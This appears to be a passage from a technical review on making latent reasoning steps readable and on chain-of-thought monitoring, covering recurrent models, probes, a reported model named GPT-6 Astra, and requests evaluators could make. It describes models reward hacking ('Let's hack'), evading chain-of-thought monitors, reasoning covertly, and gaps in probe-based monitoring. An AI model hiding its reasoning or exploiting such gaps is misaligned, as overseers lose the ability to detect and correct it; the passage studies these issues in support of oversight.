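Coconut's answers on ProsQA largely stopped following edits once latent states had replaced all the written steps. Jin and colleagues first tested whether the change of stage caused this by keeping the model at two latent states for six more epochs before adding the third. During those epochs, its answers followed 64% to 69% of the edits. The rate then fell from 65% to 44% at the first checkpoint with three latent states. On three-step problems, which no longer had any written reasoning, it fell from 63% to 25%.

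Resetting the optimizer probably did not cause the large falls in the share of edits followed. The Coconut run reset it after every epoch, but the share changed by an average of only 0.4 points between epochs within a stage. The large falls came when the stage changed or just afterwards.

They then tried two ways to preserve the lost behaviour. The first gives each latent state a target through the model's own output layer:

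$$L_{\text{target}} = -\log p(c_t \mid z_t)$$

Here c_t is the first token of the category that step t reaches. If the step is "Every wumpus is a zhorpus", the state has to predict the first token of "zhorpus". In a sample of training questions, 17% of the targets were ambiguous because they shared their first token with another category in the same question.

The second change, replay, treats about 30% of the training examples as if they were still at an earlier stage, with at least one step written out. The model therefore trains on the same kinds of step both as text and as latent states.

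All runs in the table started from the same checkpoint, taken before latent states were added. Each cell gives accuracy on the original questions, then the share of correctly answered questions for which the model also followed the edit.

| Training | All steps latent | Two latent states, later steps written |
|---|---|---|
| Standard schedule | 89.6% / 10.1% | 89.5% / 10.1% |
| Step targets | 95.6% / 29.6% | 84.6% / 27.4% |
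| Replay | 91.7% / 9.3% | 83.6% / 53.2% |
| Both | 95.8% / 28.2% | 88.0% / 55.5% |

Step targets nearly tripled the share of edits the model followed when all steps were latent, and accuracy rose too. A second set of runs, from a later checkpoint, gave a similar result. But the share, near 30%, is still worse than guessing and far below the 72.5% of a model that wrote out all its steps.

Replay helped only when the model could write its later steps. It seems to have preserved the ability to reason in text without improving the latent reasoning. These results come from one small model on one task, and Jin and colleagues describe them as a proof of concept.

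### Scoring an answer after every pass

A recursive model can produce a draft answer after every pass and learn from the correct answer alone. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, trained a network with 27 million parameters on about 1,000 examples per puzzle type, without any written reasoning. It keeps a fast state, which it updates several times per cycle, and a slow state, which it updates once. After a few cycles, called a segment, the output layer turns the slow state into a complete answer, such as a filled Sudoku grid. Training compares this grid with the solution, updates the weights and starts the next segment from the current states. For segment m,

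$$L_m = -\log p(y \mid z^{(m)}), \qquad z^{(m)} = F(\text{stop}(z^{(m-1)}), x)$$

Here z^(m) contains both states, and "stop" means that training treats the previous states as constants. The loss on a later draft therefore can't directly train an earlier segment to pass on useful information.

*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) simplified this design into the Tiny Recursive Model, a single two-layer network with an answer state y and a reasoning state z. Accuracy on a set of very hard Sudoku puzzles rose from 55.0% to 87.4%. The paper also cites an analysis by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI grid-puzzle benchmarks. In that analysis, scoring several successive drafts instead of one raised the Hierarchical Reasoning Model's accuracy from 19% to 39%. *Random Recursive Models* (2026) likewise found that training with a loss on successive drafts seemed to be a main reason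 for performance on Sudoku and ARC-AGI-1.

The loss makes only y directly readable. In one Sudoku example, decoding y gave the solution, while decoding z gave a grid with gaps and repeated digits. *Latent Reasoning in TRMs is Secretly a Policy Improvement Operator* (2025) points out that the loss affects z only through y, so this difference is unsurprising.

Merging the two states into one readable state lowered accuracy on the same puzzles to 71.9%. Jolicoeur-Martineau attributes the drop to a single state having to hold both the draft and the reasoning. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) instead argues that the slow updates to y prevent overfitting, since a single-state version got over 99% of its training examples right but at most 57.4% of its test examples. If the second explanation is right, another way of preventing overfitting might make one readable state work as well as two.

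Successive drafts can still be informative. Wang and colleagues decoded the Hierarchical Reasoning Model's drafts and saw several candidate routes through a maze narrow to one, while the Sudoku drafts looked like a search that backtracks from dead ends. They present this as a preliminary look, and the drafts show which cells changed but not why. *Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model* (2026) tracked drafts and the model's estimate of whether each was correct. The model solved some puzzles early and some late, and on others it got stuck on a wrong solution. Even without the solution, an inspector can check whether a Sudoku draft breaks the rules.

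### When a readable state is only a by-product

Suppose a latent state stores 7, but the model gets 35 by computing 15 + 20 directly from the question. The answer loss is low because 35 is correct, and the reconstruction loss is low because a decoder can recover the 7 from the latent state. Adding the two losses doesn't penalise the model for failing to use the 7 to get 35.

Something like this may happen in SIM-CoT. It uses a reconstruction loss, but when Cui and colleagues tested it on ProsQA, it hardly depended on its latent states.

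Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, tested whether the model uses the information that probes can read from its latent state. Linear probes recovered facts such as whether a Sudoku row broke a rule or a maze path reached its goal, with about 90% accuracy by the last segment. Removing the directions that the probes used did no more damage than removing random directions. This shows that the model didn't depend on those particular directions, but it could still have used the same information from elsewhere in the state.

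Setting the entire slow state to zero had a much larger effect. On Sudoku, it lowered the share of correct cells by 6.8 points at the first segment and by 26.0 at the last. Stopping updates to the fast state had almost no effect. The slow state, which is the readable one, therefore did carry the developing solution.

Mazes gave a different result. When Rodrigues and Kang replaced the fast state with one from another maze, the rate of valid paths fell by 43 to 56 points from the fifth segment onwards. Replacing the slow state had little effect until the last segment. The intermediate route was therefore mainly in the fast state, which the output layer does not read, even though probes found information about the path in both states.

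### Rerunning the tests after training

A developer who adds a readability loss should train two models from the same checkpoint, with the same data and schedule, and apply the loss to only one. If the loss made that model rely more on its latent states, replacing them with averages, scaled noise or states from other problems should change more answers than it does in the other model. Jin and colleagues used this paired design but tested the retrained models only with edits, so it is unclear whether step targets made the latent states matter more.

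An edit is more informative when the inspector tracks the decoded value as well as the answer. If (3 + 4) × 5 becomes (3 + 6) × 5, the intermediate value should change from 7 to 9 and the answer from 35 to 45:

| | Answer becomes 45 | Answer stays 35 |
|---|---|---|
| State now reads 9 | The model may be using the state | The readable value is probably a by-product |
| State still reads 7 | The model probably computes the answer elsewhere | The model probably ignores the edit |

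This check would be especially useful for the step-target model, which kept its old answer after about 70% of the edits. If its latent states had followed those edits correctly, the training would have produced readable steps that the model mostly did not use.

When the state reads 9 and the answer becomes 45, the inspector should copy that state into the original problem. The answer there should also become 45. Step targets allow a more precise swap, because the output layer gives a direction for each token. The inspector can subtract the direction for 7, add the one for 9, and repeat the test with a random change of the same size. If the swap makes 9 appear in the vocabulary projection but the answer stays 35, it has changed the reading without changing the calculation. The model may still recover the 7 from another position, so the inspector should also edit several positions at once.

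The method used to read the latent states should differ from the one used in training. A model trained with step targets will tend to show the expected token under vocabulary projection because the loss trains it to. A decoder trained with the model also needs the control in which states are shuffled between problems. A developer who later fine-tunes the model without the readability loss needs to rerun all these tests, because the way the states encode reasoning steps may change.

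### Costs and problems without a gold trace

Staged prediction, matching, reconstruction and step targets all need intermediate steps for every training problem. GSM8k-Aug includes them, but most tasks have no comparable dataset. A developer could use steps written by another model and keep only those that end in the right answer, but some would still contain mistakes. Uesato and colleagues found faulty steps in solutions that reached correct answers.

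These losses also favour one way of solving the problem. A network can correctly solve (3 + 4) × 5 by adding 3 × 5 and 4 × 5, but a step target of 7 would penalise it. Training towards a single next step may also leave fewer candidates in each state, although the evidence from Cui and colleagues is weak. When Chen and colleagues gave every token of the written steps its own latent state, accuracy approached but did not exceed that of written steps. They conclude that imitating a trace limits the model to the quality of that trace.

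The effect on accuracy depends on the loss and on how the model runs. On arithmetic, the matching loss lowered accuracy by 8.0 points, while the reconstruction loss raised it. On ProsQA, step targets raised accuracy by 6.0 points when all steps were latent but lowered it by 4.9 points when the model wrote its later steps. Making latent states readable doesn't seem to require sacrificing accuracy, at least in the small GPT-2 used in both sets of experiments.

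The methods differ most when there is no gold trace:

| Method | What could replace the trace | What an inspector could read |
|---|---|---|
| Staged prediction | Steps from another model | The later steps that the states help the model write |
| Matching or reconstruction | Steps from another model | An approximate or decoded version of those steps, including their mistakes |
| Step targets | Values that a program computes, such as nodes on a path | Those values, through vocabulary projection |
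| Scoring every pass | Nothing, because the correct answer is enough | A series of draft answers |

Scoring every pass is the easiest method to apply, but it suits problems whose answers have many parts, such as a grid or a route. For 12 × 34, it would not train the model to show the intermediate product 12 × 4 = 48.

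## What can be monitored in deployed models

The tests described so far need access to a model's activations, which outsiders rarely get for commercial models. Developers have that access, but they still rely heavily on reading the reasoning that a model writes out as text, which is a simpler kind of oversight.

### Why developers read the chain of thought

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that written reasoning gives developers an unusual chance to notice when a model intends to misbehave. Reinforcement learning teaches reasoning models to write a long chain of thought before they act. If the reward depends only on the outcome, training puts no direct pressure on the written steps, just as answer-only training puts none on latent states. A model may therefore write down an intention that it has learned to keep out of its answers. Models have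 written phrases such as "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a test. A monitor, usually another language model, can read this text and flag it.

Some of this openness is only a habit, which further training could change. But Korbak and colleagues also argue that models have to write their reasoning down when a task is hard enough:

1. Within one forward pass, information only moves up the layers, so the number of layers limits how many operations can happen in sequence.
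2. A longer computation has to store an intermediate result where the lower layers can read it.
3. In a standard transformer, the only such place is the text.
4. Models learn to write from human text, so by default people can understand what they store there.

The fourth point is an observation about current models and could stop being true. Korbak and colleagues also warn that a chain of thought can leave out the incriminating part, and that some harmful actions may need little reasoning.

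The argument assumes that only a modest amount of computation fits between one token and the next. Suppose a task needs S layers of computation in sequence and the model has D layers available per token. Before it can answer, the model has to write at least

$$\lceil S/D \rceil - 1$$

tokens. The blog Astral Codex Ten imagines a harmful plan that takes 1,000 layers to work out. With 100 layers per token, the model must write at least nine tokens along the way. With 200 layers it must write four, and with 1,000 it need not write any. Real models probably need many more, because one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries at most about 16 bits.

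Looping increases D. If a four-layer model runs its middle two layers three times, each token gets eight layers of computation. The limit is higher but remains as long as the number of passes is fixed. Continuous thoughts can remove it, because the model could finish the task in them before writing anything. In 2025, Korbak and colleagues listed both designs as threats to monitoring.

### Reports and measurements on GPT-6 Astra

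On 1 September 2026, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI had built its new model, GPT-6 Astra, with recurrent depth. The claim came from an anonymous source with knowledge of Astra's development (Hashim 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt responded that, if true, it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of Astra's computation "is within a factor of two of GPT-4". He did not deny that Astra uses recurrence, and OpenAI pointed to his reply when Hashim asked for details. Greenblatt and Pachocki had both co-authored Korbak et al. (2025).

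| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Astra uses recurrent depth | An anonymous source; OpenAI has not publicly confirmed or denied it |
| Its depth is at most twice GPT-4's | Pachocki's statement, without a figure for either model |
| Its chain of thought reveals less than its predecessor's | OpenAI's measurements |
| It can solve much harder mathematics without written reasoning | Measurements by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) |
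| Recurrence caused these changes | Inference |

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirms that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but doesn't mention the architecture. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the measurements, which come from tests where Astra does a task and a second model answers a question about what Astra did. For example, the testers may add a hint to a problem and ask whether it influenced Astra's answer. The second model sees only Astra's chain of thought, only its actions and output, or everything.

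Astra's chain of thought was less informative than Sol's at most lengths. Much of the overall gap arose because Astra wrote less, and sometimes nothing. The gap narrowed for longer chains of thought but persisted in two of the test environments. Monitors given everything generally did worse with Astra than with Sol, while those given only actions did better, though OpenAI attributes part of that gain to quirks of the tests.

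AISI measured how well Astra solves competition mathematics in a single forward pass. It estimated that Astra can solve about half of the problems that take a person 30.9 minutes, while Sol can solve about half of those that take a person 3.6 minutes. AISI warns that the estimate for Astra may be too high if Astra had seen some of the problems in training.

Astra also has more control over its written reasoning than Sol. When testers gave instructions about the style or content of that reasoning, Astra followed them in 60.9% of chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, compared with 16.1% for Sol. Six months earlier, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* had presented the lack of this ability as reassuring. OpenAI says in the system card that it is "quite confident" that architectural changes don't account for the increase, but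 this leaves open whether the architecture helped Astra solve problems without text.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (10 November 2026) found that better text prediction by the base model and some architectural changes improve models' ability to reason without a chain of thought. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase their ability to control the chain of thought. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more capable. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, models with more control were not always better at evading monitors in the study's tests.

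Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests.

### Alarm about lost oversight

Some critics care less about Astra's exact depth than about the precedent it sets. According to Hashim, they think no company should weaken monitoring to improve performance, because others may follow. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*, reports fears that Astra is a step towards models with opaque reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor* predicts that within a year, chain-of-thought monitoring will very probably no longer be able to do its current job.

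OpenAI's measurements justify concern about the decline, whatever caused it, but the evidence that recurrence caused it is much weaker. Astra differs from Sol in training and reportedly in architecture, and a model can write less because its training favoured short reasoning or because it has become better at the task. To isolate the effect of recurrence, a developer would have to train otherwise identical models with and without the loop.

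There is little evidence from small looped models that extra passes can easily replace written reasoning. Huginn solved no more GSM8K problems with 256 passes than with 32, but it solved several times as many when it wrote out its steps. A frontier model with the same design might make much better use of extra passes.

Experiments on small models can't show whether the worry about precedent is justified, because that depends on what companies do. There is at least a commercial reason for the worry. Inc. Russia cites earlier OpenAI research in which a smaller model with a long chain of thought sometimes matched a stronger model with a short one. The smaller model was easier to monitor but needed more computation.

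### Whether a few extra passes matter

Astral Codex Ten argues that total depth between tokens is what matters for safety, however the developer achieves it, so a model that runs its 100 layers twice is no more worrying than an ordinary 200-layer model. It notes that developers have been adding layers for years without similar protests. In its view, repeated layers should help less than new ones because they add no new knowledge. The blog also argues that nobody can yet train a model to loop until it has finished a long task, since models learn to reason largely from human writing.

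The evidence supports the claim that long tasks still need text. In the star-graph experiments, models could search much deeper when they wrote out the path. In a more direct test, OpenAI gave Astra mathematics problems to solve covertly during other work, choosing ones that normally took it 1,000 to 32,000 tokens of output each. A monitor that saw everything always noticed when Astra was working on them. This is good evidence that Astra can't yet do such long reasoning out of sight, although the monitor knew to look for irrelevant mathematics, and an unfamiliar plan could be harder to recognise.

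Depth alone is a poor guide to what a model can do in one pass, so Pachocki's factor of two is less reassuring than it sounds. In Ma and Sojoudi's construction for graph search, going from 8 layers to 16 raises the look-ahead from 33 steps to 8,193, but extra layers didn't help Xu and colleagues' small transformers. Doubling the depth could greatly increase what a model can do in one pass or have no effect, depending on what the model learns in training.

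AISI's estimate for Astra is more than eight times its estimate for Sol. OpenAI hasn't published Sol's depth, so outsiders can't tell whether Astra's extra ability came with extra depth. Astra may also recognise patterns or use a shorter method, so the result doesn't show that it carries out half an hour of human reasoning step by step. This hardly matters for oversight, because the monitor has no text to read either way. Tasks that take days probably still leave a written record, but a harmful action that needs only a little planning might not.

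### Reading activations instead

OpenAI hopes to rely less on text. According to the system card, developers could also monitor activations, ask models to confess, or combine several methods. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes a monitoring system for internal use. Its first layer consists of activation probes. Another model then reviews the agent's reasoning and actions, and further layers investigate anything suspicious.

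NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that OpenAI sends a random 5% of the activity that passes the probes for further review, to estimate how much the probes miss. If reviewers found ten problems in that sample, about 200 would probably have passed in total. The article also reports that internal coding traffic and training runs for frontier models skip the probes and go straight to the model-based reviewer because the probes are so sensitive, so OpenAI still depends on text and actions to monitor that traffic.

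These probes are also narrower than the methods for reading latent steps. They can flag activity that resembles known misbehaviour without showing what the model plans to do or why. Reconstructing the plan would be much harder. Swaps have confirmed a few intermediate values in CODI, but only on simple problems whose structure the researchers already knew. Natural language autoencoders often get details wrong, and they seem to be untested on looped models.

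Looped models may be easier to monitor if the number of passes varied during training, as it did for Huginn, because the model then had to produce usable output after almost any pass. A developer could record the most probable next tokens after each pass and give them to a monitor. This would show how the model's prediction changed, but not necessarily why.

*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) suggests that developers may have to train another model to translate reasoning that people can't read. So far, research on small models supports using internal readings to supplement written reasoning, but not to replace it.

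### What an outside evaluator could ask for

Korbak and colleagues recommend that developers publish monitorability results in system cards. They also suggest that a developer who deploys an architecture without a readable chain of thought should document that decision. For a model that may use latent steps, an evaluator could make more specific requests:

| Request | What the answer would help establish |
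|---|---|
| Layers per pass, and passes per token in training and in deployment, including the maximum | How much computation can happen between tokens, and whether a change of settings could increase it |
| Whether any latent state returns as the input at a later position | Whether there is a fixed limit per token at all |
| Which outputs each training loss scored: the last pass, every pass or the written reasoning | What the latent states are likely to show, and whether training rewarded reasoning for looking acceptable |
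| Results without written reasoning, repeated with fewer and more passes | Whether extra passes replace text |
| Monitorability at each number of passes, for chains of thought of equal length | Whether extra passes make the text less informative or only shorter |
| Results of swapping latent states, with random swaps for comparison | Whether a claimed reading corresponds to something the model uses |
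| Latent states and the full chain of thought for problems that the evaluator chooses | Whether an outsider can reproduce the developer's findings |

The number of passes means little without the number of layers. A model that runs a 20-layer block four times, with five more layers at each end, applies 90 layers per token. A model that runs a 60-layer block twice, with the same number of layers at each end, applies 130.

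An evaluator doesn't need a copy of the weights for most of these tests. The developer could first commit to a method for reading the hidden states. The evaluator could then supply new problems and specify which states to swap, and the developer would run the tests and return the states and answers. This order prevents the developer from adjusting the method to fit the test problems.

Outside evaluators already have incomplete access to models' written reasoning. AISI found that up to 80% of the summaries of Astra's reasoning were missing in long simulated cyber tests. Apollo Research could read Astra's chain of thought on only two of three testing days. It had no access to GPT-5.6 Sol's chain of thought, so it used the older GPT-5.5 for comparison.

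An evaluator could also ask what result would make the developer stop. OpenAI says in the system card that it won't accept a further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that its models' good behaviour carries over to new situations, but the card doesn't specify the limit.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes two easy-to-run measures for tracking changes between models. Legibility is how easily a reader can follow the reasoning, and coverage is how much of the reasoning needed for the answer appears in the text. A language model can rate both. A high score doesn't show that the model used what it wrote, so the evaluator should also change a written step and check whether the answer changes.
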